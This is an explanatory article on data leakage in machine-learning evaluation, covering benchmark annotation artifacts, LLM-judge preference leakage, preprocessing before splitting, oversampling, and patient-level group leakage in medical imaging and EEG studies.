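Many language benchmarks consist of examples that people wrote to instructions. The writer receives a question or a sentence and has to produce a correct answer, a wrong answer or a contradiction. If writers use a characteristic style for each of these, a model can guess the label from the style without doing the task. Such a stylistic clue is called an annotation artifact.

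Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, looked for artifacts in benchmarks that test whether a model can recognise true statements and valid inferences. They computed six features from each answer, without looking at the question:

- whether the answer opens with a negation;
- how many negation words it contains;
- how often it hedges, with words such as "probably";
- its length in words;
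- the average length of its words;
- the share of its words that are distinct.

They then trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In cross-validation, they kept both answers to a question in the same fold. None of the six features contains information about the subject, so an AUC well above 0.5 means style and correctness are linked.

| Benchmark | Task | AUC from style alone |
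|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Spot the answer that a language model made up | 0.973 |
| HaluBench, part taken from HaluEval | Same | 0.971 |
| MedHallu | Same, for medical questions | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, two-choice version | Pick the true answer, mostly about popular misconceptions | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Same | 0.591 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 0.525 |
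| PIQA | Choose the sensible way to do an everyday physical task | 0.509 |

In HaluEval, the clue is answer length. The made-up answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval with the original labels, so those items have the same length difference. A detector trained on one part of this data and tested on another could score very well by counting words.

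Word count alone predicts MedHallu's labels less well, with an AUC of 0.710. But its correct answers are conclusions from research abstracts, while a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a classifier can use any difference in style between the two sources to guess the label.

The SNLI figure understates the problem. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues showed that a model could label about 67% of SNLI items correctly from the second sentence alone, while random guessing among the three labels would get about a third right. A test that uses only six features is very coarse, so a low AUC is weak evidence that a benchmark is clean.

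A stronger classifier finds more, but its results are harder to interpret. Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fine-tuned language model picked the right answer on TruthfulQA 83% of the time without seeing the questions. Some of that accuracy may come from knowledge, because a model that knows which of two statements is true doesn't always need the question. This ambiguity doesn't arise with the six features.

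Negation is the main clue in TruthfulQA. The word "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones, and "no" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC falls from 0.715 to 0.592. The questions are about misconceptions, so the truth is often that nothing happens, and Namjoo and colleagues accept that a negative answer is often appropriate. But they object to using the benchmark as a general measure of truthfulness when a preference for denials earns so many points. That objection seems right, although the audit doesn't show that any particular language model relies on the clue.

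They propose to repair such benchmarks by deleting the worst pairs of answers, with a procedure called Audit-Prune. It gives each pair the score

b = Σ |β| × |Δ|

where β is the weight of a feature in the classifier and Δ is the difference between the correct and the incorrect answer on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum includes only the features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole. The program deletes the pair with the highest b, refits the classifier, and repeats this until the AUC is at most 0.53. It then restores any deleted pair that doesn't push the AUC back above the limit. On TruthfulQA this left 476 of 790 pairs, with an AUC of 0.528.

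That AUC is low partly by construction, because the program keeps deleting pairs until these six features no longer predict the label. The same caveat applies to a comparison with AFLite, an older filter that deletes the examples a group of classifiers can most easily predict from numerical representations of the text. AFLite left an AUC of 0.603 at the same dataset size, but it was not designed to target the six features.

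A separate, more persuasive test used 131 new question pairs with the usual style reversed, so that the false answers were long, negative and hedged while the true ones were short and positive. The team trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models, using either the full TruthfulQA or the pruned version. For five of the nine models, pruning significantly raised accuracy on the reversed questions, in the statistical sense. With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing, so pruning had not entirely removed the classifier's reliance on style.

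Pruning also changed what the benchmark covers. It kept all six pairs in the misinformation category but only one of ten on politics and three of 16 on nutrition. The old and new rankings of 14 language models were similar, with a correlation of 0.915.

### Habits of individual annotators

Individual writers also have their own habits. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied what happens when the same few people write both the training and the test examples, which was common practice. They used three datasets: MultiNLI (MNLI), with about 402,500 examples written by 380 people; CommonsenseQA, with 11,096 by 132; and OpenBookQA, which has science questions, with 5,457 by 84. One person wrote 24% of the OpenBookQA examples. The researchers trained BERT, then a leading language model, in three experiments.

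With the writer's ID added to each example, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, though the CommonsenseQA gain could be chance (p = 0.12). An ID can help identify the correct option only in combination with the text, for example if one writer tends to make the correct option the most detailed.

Next they removed the IDs and trained the model to recognise each dataset's five most productive writers from their examples. The F1 scores were 0.76 to 0.91 for CommonsenseQA, 0.8 for the top OpenBookQA writer, and below 0.5 for MNLI. So a model can often identify who wrote a CommonsenseQA or OpenBookQA question without the ID.

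In the last experiment, they tested the model on examples from writers who were absent from the training set, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups of new writers, by between 12 and 23 points. These test sets were small, with roughly 44 to 131 questions each, but all five drops were large. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for about half of the groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI, and rose for the rest.

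A drop could mean that the new writers ask harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues took one productive writer at a time and moved 10%, 20% or 30% of their examples into the training set, keeping its size constant. If the questions were just hard, training on a few more of them should make little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for every writer they tried. On MNLI it hardly changed, so the differences there probably reflect difficulty. Some of the improvement may come from writers returning to the same topics as well as from their style, but either way, the random split had given the model an advantage it would lose with a new writer.

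Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training and test sets. This is a group split, with each writer as a group. It works only against habits that differ between writers. If all writers make wrong answers longer, the test set will contain the same artifact as the training set.

### Models that write the training data and grade the test

Language models now do much of the annotation. Developers train a new model, the student, on answers written by a stronger model, and then ask a strong model to judge the student's answers. If the judge is related to the model that wrote the training answers, it may favour the student for having learned a style it prefers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in *Preference Leakage*. It can occur even when no test question is in the training data.

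They distinguish three relationships between the generator and the judge. The two can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, meaning that developers built it by training the other model further or by training on that model's output. Or the two can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a small student model on each set of answers, first using copies of Mistral 7B and then copies of Qwen 2.5 14B. They used versions without instruction training so that the students wouldn't already have learned another model's style. The three generators then judged the students' answers in pairs, on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0.

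The bias measure compares how often a student wins before its own teacher and before the other student's teacher. Write W(i, j) for the win rate of student i when model j is the judge. For student i the excess is

(W(i, i) − A) / A, where A = (W(i, i) + W(i, j)) / 2

and the preference leakage score is the average of the two students' excesses. Suppose each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%. Then A is 50%, each excess is 10/50, and the score is 20%.

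| Pair of generators and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could still be biased judges despite the near-zero scores in the last row. The measure detects a bias only if the two judges disagree, so it would miss a shared preference for the same style. All the large scores involve Gemini, which fits this explanation, but Li and colleagues didn't test it.

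For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the bias weakened as the relation became more distant. In the inheritance case, an existing student of the judge generated the training answers for a new student.

| Relation between generator and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, with different prompts | 22.3% |
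| Same family, close versions (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, distant versions (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

Inheritance is the most troubling case in practice because the bias was almost as strong as with the same model, and developers seldom disclose where their training data came from.

The score also depended on the training method, falling from 23.6% to 5.2% when the generator only chose between pairs of existing answers and the student learned from its choices. When the team mixed the generated answers with text from other sources, the bias shrank roughly in proportion to the share of generated text, but there was no threshold below which it vanished.

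Judges apparently don't favour their own students' answers because they recognise them. When asked to identify those answers, they did about as well as guessing. But the students' writing does differ detectably, since a small classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. In a later test, the team had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style while keeping the content, and the bias score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was also smallest on mathematics, where there is a definite answer and less room for taste.

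Li and colleagues tested several corrections with GPT-4 as the judge, using comparisons that people had already judged. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred its own student models than wrongly preferred competing models. Telling it to be fair did not reduce this difference. Adjusting its scores with a separate calibration set cut the difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points, which is still a substantial bias.

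### When an annotator's habits are legitimate signal

One could object to keeping training and test annotators separate if the same people will label future data. A model that has learned their habits would then continue to predict well. On this view, nothing has leaked, because the information will be available in real use.

For some tasks, the annotator's identity is a proper input. People disagree about whether a comment is offensive, for example, and some researchers train models to predict each person's answer instead of averaging the answers. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 such algorithms on 46 datasets. They put at least one rating from every annotator into the training set because the algorithms can't work without it. This is the opposite of what Geva and colleagues recommend, but it is right for this purpose.

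In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) show that the benefit of giving a model annotator IDs depends on how the data is split. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings of qualities such as politeness and offensiveness, using five combined datasets with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. When they split the data by text, so that the test set had new texts but familiar annotators, adding annotator IDs greatly improved the predictions. When they split it by annotator, so that the test annotators were new, the IDs made almost no difference.

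The split also changed what the researchers could conclude about demographics. Giving the model each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions under the split by text, but the gain almost disappeared under the split by annotator. Orlikowski and colleagues compared people with rare and common profiles and found that the information helped mainly when nobody else in the test set shared a person's combination of attributes, so that the profile worked as an ID. A score from the split by text was a sound forecast for those annotators, but it would have been misleading as evidence that the model had learned how social groups differ.

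The right split therefore depends on what the researchers want to claim:

| Claim about the model | What must be new in the test set |
|---|---|
| It predicts how these annotators will rate new texts | The texts |
| It predicts how other people will rate the same texts | The annotators |
| It predicts how other people will rate new texts | The texts and the annotators |
| It can answer science questions, whoever writes them | The questions and their writers |

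*Beyond Demographics* splits its data by annotator, so the test texts could also appear in training with other people's ratings. The split therefore supports only the claim in the second row.

A well-founded claim about known annotators may not hold equally for all of them. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that the algorithms did worse on annotators who often disagreed with others. For each additional standard deviation of disagreement, the mean squared error rose by 2.5% of the squared width of the rating scale, or 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The number of ratings an annotator had given made no significant difference.

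The objection is much weaker for tasks such as OpenBookQA, because the answer to a science question, unlike a politeness rating, doesn't depend on who gives it. People use the benchmark to find out whether a model can reason about science. Even if the same 84 people wrote all future questions, and a random split therefore accurately forecast the model's score on them, part of that score would still come from what the model had learned about the writers.

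The same distinction applies when a model is the judge. A developer who claims only that GPT-4o prefers the new model can use GPT-4o as the judge, whatever data the new model was trained on. To claim that the new model gives better answers, the developer needs human judges or a judge model unrelated to the one that wrote the training data.

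## Preparation: steps computed on the whole dataset before it is split

After labelling, researchers clean the records and convert them into a form an algorithm can use. Sasse and colleagues distinguish steps that process each record on its own from steps that compute something across many records. Converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius is a step of the first kind and can't carry information between records. But if researchers subtract the average temperature, and records that later go into the test set contributed to that average, information about those records reaches the training data.

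The damage depends largely on whether the step uses the labels. Steps that use only the inputs usually raise or lower the score slightly, but steps that use the labels can make random numbers appear to predict the labels almost perfectly.

### Steps that use only the inputs

Scaling puts features in comparable ranges, usually by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without it, an algorithm that compares distances would give far more weight to income in dollars than to age in years. If a researcher scales the whole dataset before splitting it, the means and standard deviations used to scale the training data depend partly on the test records. With thousands of records, leaving out the test records would barely change those values. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, compared scaling before and after the split on a dataset of 7,043 telephone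 customers, some of whom had cancelled their contracts. Mean accuracy was 0.7669 either way.

Filling in missing values, called imputation, can be just as harmless. The simplest method replaces each gap with the feature's median, so only one number per feature carries information from the test set into the training data. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) found that computing medians or scaling factors on all records changed the AUC by about a tenth of a percentage point or less on average. More elaborate methods fit a model that predicts each missing value from the other columns. The whole model can then carry test-set information into the training data, and the leak can be severe if the label is one of those columns.

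Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many correlated features with a few weighted sums, chosen to capture as much of the variation between records as possible. If PCA is run before the split, the test records help determine the weights. When there are few records and thousands of features, one unusual record can pull a component towards itself, so the components may describe the test records better than they would describe new ones. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) cites experiments on gene-activity data in which PCA before cross-validation made the error estimates too low.

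Many careful researchers run label-free steps on the whole dataset before splitting it. Moscovich and Rosset read 20 papers from 18 months of the journal *Science* that used cross-validated prediction, and seven had done this. The user guide for LIBSVM, a popular software package, recommends scaling all the data before splitting. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, says that "initial unsupervised screening steps can be done before samples are left out", and gives the example of keeping the 1,000 features with the highest variance. The argument is that a step that doesn't use the labels can't give any feature an unfair advantage.

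### Why label-free steps can bias a score in either direction

Moscovich and Rosset use the same kind of example as the textbook to show that this exemption is wrong. They define the bias as the expected error on the validation records minus the expected error on new records, so a positive bias makes the model look worse than it is.

In the simplest case, each record has p independent random features, and the outcome depends on all of them. A researcher keeps the one feature with the largest sum of squares over n training records and one validation record, then fits a line to predict the outcome from it. A feature is more likely to be chosen if the validation record has an extreme value on it, so the validation record tends to be more extreme on the chosen feature than a new record would be. This magnifies any error in the fitted slope and makes the validation error too high. The bias approaches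 p/n as p grows with n fixed, and vanishes as n grows with p fixed.

This can lead a researcher who trusts the validation score to reject the better model. In a simulation with 100 features and 20 to 25 training records, the fitted model had a higher validation error than predicting zero every time, but it did better on new records.

Grouping rare categories can have the opposite effect. Suppose there are 20 equally common categories, 20 training records and one validation record. The researcher merges every category with fewer than two of the 21 records into a "rare" group and predicts the overall average for it. For each of the other categories, they predict the average outcome of its training records. Outcomes don't vary within a category, so one training record is enough for a perfect prediction and all errors come from the rare group.

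The validation record counts towards its own category's total. It lands in the rare group only if no training record shares its category, which has probability 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. A new record lands there if its category occurs at most once among the 21 records, which has probability 0.95²¹ + 21 × 0.05 × 0.95²⁰, or 0.72. Validation therefore reports half the true error. For C categories, the bias is

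−(n/C) × (1 − 1/C)ⁿ

in units of the variance between categories. In further simulations, which used a higher cutoff for "rare", the sign could flip when Moscovich and Rosset added noise to the outcomes or changed the number of validation records.

In these examples the bias shrinks as the dataset grows, but that isn't guaranteed for every preparation step. Moscovich and Rosset construct a contrived step that leaves every record in the dataset unchanged and maps all other records to a single point. The step wouldn't affect validation scores, but the model would make the same prediction for every new case.

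These findings come from theory and simulation, and Moscovich and Rosset say that the effect on real research still needs study. Scaling thousands of records before a split is probably a flaw without consequences. Preprocessing before the split is riskier with 40 patients and 10,000 genes, or with a column full of rare categories, and nobody can tell in advance whether it will raise or lower the score.

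### Choosing features by their link to the label

Researchers with thousands of features often keep only those most strongly related to the label. If they rank the features on the whole dataset, the list of features they keep depends on the test labels, even though it contains only column names.

Using the whole dataset's labels to select features can make the cross-validated error far too low. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, whose textbook allows screening before the split if it ignores the labels, showed this with simulated data. They generated 50 records, 25 in each of two classes, with 5,000 random features unrelated to the class, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. They then kept the 100 features most correlated with the class across all 50 records and cross-validated a nearest-neighbour classifier on them. The average cross-validated error over 50 simulations was 3%.

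A rough calculation explains the low figure. Across 50 records, the correlation between a random feature and the class has a standard deviation of about 1/√49, or 0.14. The best 100 of 5,000 features are the most extreme 2%, with correlations beyond ±0.33 and an average absolute value of about 0.38. A correlation of 0.38 puts the two class averages 0.82 standard deviations apart. One such feature separates the classes poorly, but 100 independent ones together put the averages 0.82 × √100, or about eight, standard deviations apart, so the classes hardly overlap.

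The held-out records show the same gap because the researcher used their labels to select the features. If the researcher instead repeats the selection in each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training records, the chosen features have no systematic link to the class in the held-out records, and the error returns to about 50%.

More records and fewer candidate features make the effect smaller but more believable. Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation*, a course page, describes a similar mistake with 200 people and 1,000 gene measurements, of which the 20 most significant go into the model. If the measurements were pure noise and half the people had cancer, the same arithmetic would put the classes about 1.7 standard deviations apart and give an apparent error of around 20%, which few readers would find suspicious.

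Ambroise and McLachlan described this bias in gene-activity studies in 2002, but researchers still make the mistake. Sasse and colleagues mention a study, since retracted, that reported 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain scans, with leakage in its feature selection.

### Replacing a category with its average label

Many algorithms need numeric inputs, and a column such as postcode may have thousands of distinct values. Target encoding replaces each postcode with the average label of the records that have it. If 30% of the borrowers in a postcode defaulted, each of them gets the value 0.3. Computing these averages before the split puts test labels into the encodings of training records with the same postcode. More importantly, it puts each test record's own label into that record's input.

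The size of that contribution follows from the definition of an average. If a category has c records with labels y₁ to y_c, its encoding is

e = (y₁ + … + y_c)/c = (1/c) × yᵢ + ((c − 1)/c) × (average label of the other records)

so the label of any record i enters its own encoding with weight 1/c. With c = 1, the encoding is the label. Practitioners often smooth the averages by adding k imaginary records with the overall average label, which lowers the weight to about 1/(c + k).

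Suppose the categories are meaningless and half of all labels are 1. The table shows what happens to held-out records, without smoothing.

| | c = 2 | c = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the record's own label | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Average encoding if the label is 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Average encoding if the label is 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| AUC from ranking records by the encoding | 0.875 | 0.58 |

With c = 2, a positive record has an encoding of 1 or 0.5, depending on its partner's label, and a negative one has 0.5 or 0. A positive therefore never ranks below a negative, and a randomly chosen pair ties a quarter of the time, so the AUC is 0.75 + 0.25/2 = 0.875. With c = 50, the average encodings of positives and negatives differ by only 0.02, which is small compared with the random variation from the other 49 labels (standard deviation 0.07). The AUC is still 0.58 when it should be 0.5.

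Sharma tested this by adding a meaningless categorical feature to eight datasets and fitting logistic regression. Encoding before the split raised the AUC by 5.87 percentage points with about two records per category, 1.24 points with ten and 0.61 points with fifty. These gains are smaller than readers might expect from the table because Sharma smoothed the averages and the models also had useful features, some of which already gave nearly perfect scores.

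Computing the averages from the training part alone removes the leak into the test score, but each training record's label still enters its own encoding. The model then relies too heavily on the encoded column and does worse on new records. Sharma's clean version therefore leaves each training record's label out of its encoding.

### Filling gaps with the outcome's help: predicting civil wars

Around 2016, political scientists began reporting that complex models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that gives each feature a single weight. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers on civil war prediction that had shared their code and data. They found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models were much better. In three of those four, the error was in how missing values were filled in (imputation).

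The first of these papers, by Muchlinski and colleagues, compared three logistic regression models with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The paper's separate test set was missing more than 95% of its values, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values there. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps in the training and test data together, using a program that predicted missing values from the other columns, including the outcome. For a test row labelled "peace", the program therefore filled in values associated with peace in the training data, and the models then used those values to predict the label.

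This is also why the random forest gained more than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan plotted agricultural exports as a share of GDP, the forest's most important variable. The original values for war and peace overlapped heavily, but the imputed ones were completely separate, and those for peace fell within a narrow range. A decision tree can isolate that range by splitting on both sides of it, whereas logistic regression can only model a risk of war that rises or falls steadily as exports increase.

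| Model | Published AUC | Rerun with the leak | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression, Hegre and Sambanis | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression, Collier and Hoeffler | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression, Fearon and Laitin | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

The corrected scores are weak evidence of how predictable civil wars are, since nearly all the test values are still estimates. The correction also required a different imputation program, because the original couldn't handle variables with no values. The change of program may therefore explain part of the fall from 0.95 to 0.64.

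The other two papers give cleaner comparisons. Both were based on the imputed dataset, in which 17.4% of values had originally been missing. Kapoor and Narayanan could correct them by running the original imputation program separately on the training and test parts. In one paper, the best random forest's score fell from 0.91 to 0.75, while logistic regression's rose from 0.77 to 0.79. In the other, the best complex model's lead over the best logistic regression shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

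### Oversampling and augmentation

Researchers oversample a rare class so that the algorithm doesn't neglect it. The best-known method is SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique. It picks a record xᵢ from the rare class and one of its nearest neighbours xⱼ in the same class, and creates a new record on the line between them:

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ random between 0 and 1

If synthetic records are generated before the split, some of those in the training set will have a test record as a parent. These are approximate copies of test records with the correct label. With a random 80/20 split, the chance that at least one of a synthetic record's two parents is in the test set is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Roy measured 36.6% in the telephone data. Synthetic records also end up in the test set, where they are easy to classify because their parents are mostly in the training set.

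Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, used random data to show the effect of applying SMOTE before the split. They generated 10,000 records with five random features and labelled a random 10% as positive. When they applied SMOTE before the split, a classifier reached an AUC of 0.95 on the "held-out" records, compared with 0.48 when they applied it afterwards.

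Vandewiele and colleagues were mainly interested in research on premature birth. A public dataset contains recordings of the electrical activity of the uterus from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended prematurely. Of 24 machine-learning studies that used it, many reported near-perfect predictions, and 11 appeared to have oversampled before splitting. Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt all 11 and ran each with oversampling before the split and again with oversampling after it. The table shows the six studies that reported an AUC for the full range of recordings. ADASYN is an oversampling method related to SMOTE.

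| Classifier and oversampling method | Published AUC | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

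With oversampling after the split, all 11 methods scored between 0.47 and 0.62, so some were no better than guessing. Vandewiele and colleagues inferred the error by matching the published scores. They had to guess some missing details, but even with the most favourable guesses they could make, they came close to the published results only by oversampling before the split. It is hard to think of another explanation that fits all 11 studies.

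Oversampling itself did no harm. In the correct order, it raised the AUC by between 1.6 and 11 points compared with no oversampling.

Oversampling before the split also distorts some scores by changing the mix of classes in the test set. In Roy's experiment, SMOTE before the split raised the average F1 score for customers who cancelled from 0.58 to 0.84. Roy attributes the rise to synthetic records made from test customers, but F1 also goes up when positives become more common. A model that catches 80% of the customers who cancel and wrongly flags 27% of the others has an F1 of 0.63 on the real data, where 27% of customers cancel, and 0.77 on a test set where half do. The F1 of Roy's logistic regression rose from 0.63 to 0.78, so the change in class mix could explain nearly all of that gain.

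The more flexible models gained 23 to 30 points, more than the mix alone could explain. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the mix, also rose.

Class weighting, an alternative to oversampling, makes errors on the rare class count for more during fitting. It creates no records that could leak. Roy's class-weighted models scored about the same in both orders.

Image augmentation carries the same risk as SMOTE. Researchers enlarge an image dataset by adding rotated, cropped or mirrored versions of each picture. If they do this before the split, a mirrored copy of a test image can end up in the training set.

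### Split first, then fit every step on the training part

The remedy for every step in this section is to fit it on the training records alone. Moscovich and Rosset treat preparation as an inseparable part of the learning algorithm, so in cross-validation it must be repeated for every fold.

```
for each fold:
    test  = the records in this fold
    train = all other records

    for each preparation step:          # scaling, imputation, PCA, selection, encoding
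        rule  = fit(step, train)        # learn means, weights, chosen columns, ...
        train = apply(rule, train)
        test  = apply(rule, test)       # same rule, no refitting

    train = oversample(train)           # the test part keeps its real records
    model = fit(algorithm, train)
    score[fold] = evaluate(model, test)

report the average score
```

For scaling, "rule" is the training mean and standard deviation, and the program subtracts that same mean from the test values and divides by that same standard deviation. Target encoding is an exception to the pseudocode, because each training record should get an average that leaves out its own label. Imputation must not use the test labels, even through a rule fitted on the training part, because the outcome is unknown when the model is in use.

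Different folds will usually select different features. This is acceptable because the average score describes the whole procedure, including the selection, rather than any particular list of features. To build the final model, the researcher runs the same procedure once more on all the records.

Preparing the training and test parts separately, each with its own averages, can still leak information. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that if cases will arrive one at a time, a rule fitted on a whole batch of test records uses information that the deployed model won't have. They prepared the test data this way when correcting two of the civil-war papers, so they describe the corrected scores as a possible upper bound.

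Common tools make it easy to split the data before preparing it. The pipeline module in scikit-learn, a Python library, bundles the preparation steps with the model and refits them together in every fold, and packages for R and Apache Spark have similar functions. These tools do not help if the dataset arrives with its gaps already filled or its features already normalised, as the reused civil-war data did. Researchers then need the raw records, or at least an account of how they were processed. In their REFORMS checklist, Kapoor and colleagues ask authors to report every transformation between the raw data and the model's input, preferably as a flow chart.

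## Splitting: related records on both sides

Fitting each preparation step on the training records alone protects the test set only if the training and test records are unrelated. Random splits often put related records in both sets, as with the repeated wrist X-rays. This group leakage lets a model score well by recognising patients from the training set.

### What a random split measures

A random split is valid when each patient contributes one record and the patients are unrelated, because the test patients are then as new to the model as future patients will be. If each patient contributes 20 records, a random split tests the model on new records from patients it was trained on. The score is then a fair estimate of how the model would do on further records from those patients, but a poor estimate of how it would do on other patients.

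Records can share sources other than a patient. Cells from one microscope slide have the same staining, readings from one machine have the same calibration, and days in the same month have similar weather. A model can learn to recognise any of these shared features.

The damage depends largely on whether recognising the source gives away the label. Suppose all of a person's records have the same label. If the model recognises the person behind a fraction r of the test records, and gets a fraction a of the others right, its accuracy is

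r + (1 − r) × a

A model that has learned nothing about the disease and picks at random between two equally common labels has a = 0.5. If it recognises the person in 90% of the test records, it scores 95%.

### Eight slices of the same brain

An MRI scan is a three-dimensional volume, but many researchers cut it into flat slices, which suit ordinary image networks and provide more training examples. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of having slices of one brain on both sides of the split. They took eight slices from each scan and trained three image networks to tell patients from healthy people. They ran every experiment twice, once with all of a person's slices on the same side and once with slices assigned at random. If a random fifth of the slices goes into the test set, each test slice has on average 5.6 of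 the other seven slices from its scan in the training set. The chance that none of the seven is there is 0.2⁷, about one in 78,000.

The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three networks. OASIS and ADNI are public collections of scans for Alzheimer's research. The public PPMI dataset and Versilia, a small clinical dataset from Italy, cover newly diagnosed Parkinson's disease.

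| Dataset | People | Split by person | Split by slice | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 200 | 67.0 | 96.7 | 29.7 |
| ADNI | 200 | 68.4 | 95.8 | 27.4 |
| OASIS, ten small samples | 34 each | 55.4 | 99.2 | 43.8 |
| PPMI | 200 | 47.7 | 94.8 | 47.1 |
| Versilia | 34 | 49.4 | 95.5 | 46.1 |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 51.1 | 94.8 | 43.7 |

On the Parkinson's scans, the networks did no better than guessing when diagnosing new people, but splitting by slice produced very high scores. Similar scores had already been published. An earlier study reported 96.25% on the same 200 OASIS participants, and its published code supports the suspicion that it split by slice.

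Cutting OASIS from 200 people to 34 lowered accuracy on new people, as expected with less data. But it raised accuracy under the slice split, perhaps because the networks had fewer people to tell apart. A researcher who relied on the slice split would conclude that a smaller dataset gives a better model.

For the run in the last row of the table, Yagis and colleagues gave each OASIS participant a random label, "patient" or "healthy", and used it for all eight of that person's slices. Nothing in a brain image could then predict a new person's label. Accuracy was close to 50% with the split by person, as it should be, but still about 95% with the split by slice.

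The labels in this run are random, so there is no disease to learn, and a network can beat 50% only by recognising a person and recalling their label. With real labels, the slice split might also produce a better model, because its training set includes slices from nearly all 200 people instead of 160.

By the formula above, an accuracy of 94.8% with a = 0.5 implies that the networks recognised the person in about 90% of slices (r ≈ 0.90). If they recognised people equally often when the labels were real, and got 67% of the remaining slices right, they would score 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.67, or 96.7%, which is what they scored. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that recognition can account for nearly all of the gain on OASIS.

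Random labels can also be used to check other datasets for leakage. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, recommend shuffling the labels, rerunning the whole analysis and seeing whether performance falls to chance. To detect group leakage, the shuffle has to give all of a person's records the same new label. If Yagis and colleagues had drawn a separate random label for each slice, recognising the person would not have helped the model, and both splits would have scored about 50%.

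Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks overfitted badly, with training accuracy often at or near 100%. Better-tuned networks might have narrowed the gap by doing better on new people. In a separate study they cite, of 666 people from ADNI, the gap was still as large as 21 points. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, was 79% with a split by person and up to 100% with a split by slice.

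### Tasks where recognition gives away less

An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and researchers usually cut a recording of several minutes into segments of a few seconds. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) used five-minute recordings, each yielding up to 150 two-second segments, from 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 49 who had memory complaints but no diagnosed impairment. When they assigned segments to training and test sets at random, a neural network classified 99.8% of the test segments correctly. When they tested it only on people whose segments were not used in training, it got 53.0% right, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

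They then tried a task in which each person has records with both labels. The network classified 1.5-second segments from 14 people with epilepsy as part of a seizure or not. Accuracy was 79.1% with segments assigned at random and 65.1% with whole people held out. The gap is 14 points instead of 47 because recognising the patient is no longer enough to determine the label. It can still help, since a network may learn what one patient's seizures look like, or match a test segment to another segment of the same seizure.

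Cells on a blood smear raise a similar problem. A widely used malaria dataset from the US National Institutes of Health has 27,558 images of single blood cells, half of them infected, from only about 200 patients. Researchers almost always split it by cell, although each filename starts with a case number. *MalariaNet* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2026) used those numbers to keep all the cells from each case on the same side of the split. The accuracy of its small network fell from 97.1% to 95.6%. An infected person's blood also contains many healthy cells, so recognising the slide doesn't reveal whether a cell is infected, and accuracy had little room to rise above 95.6% anyway.

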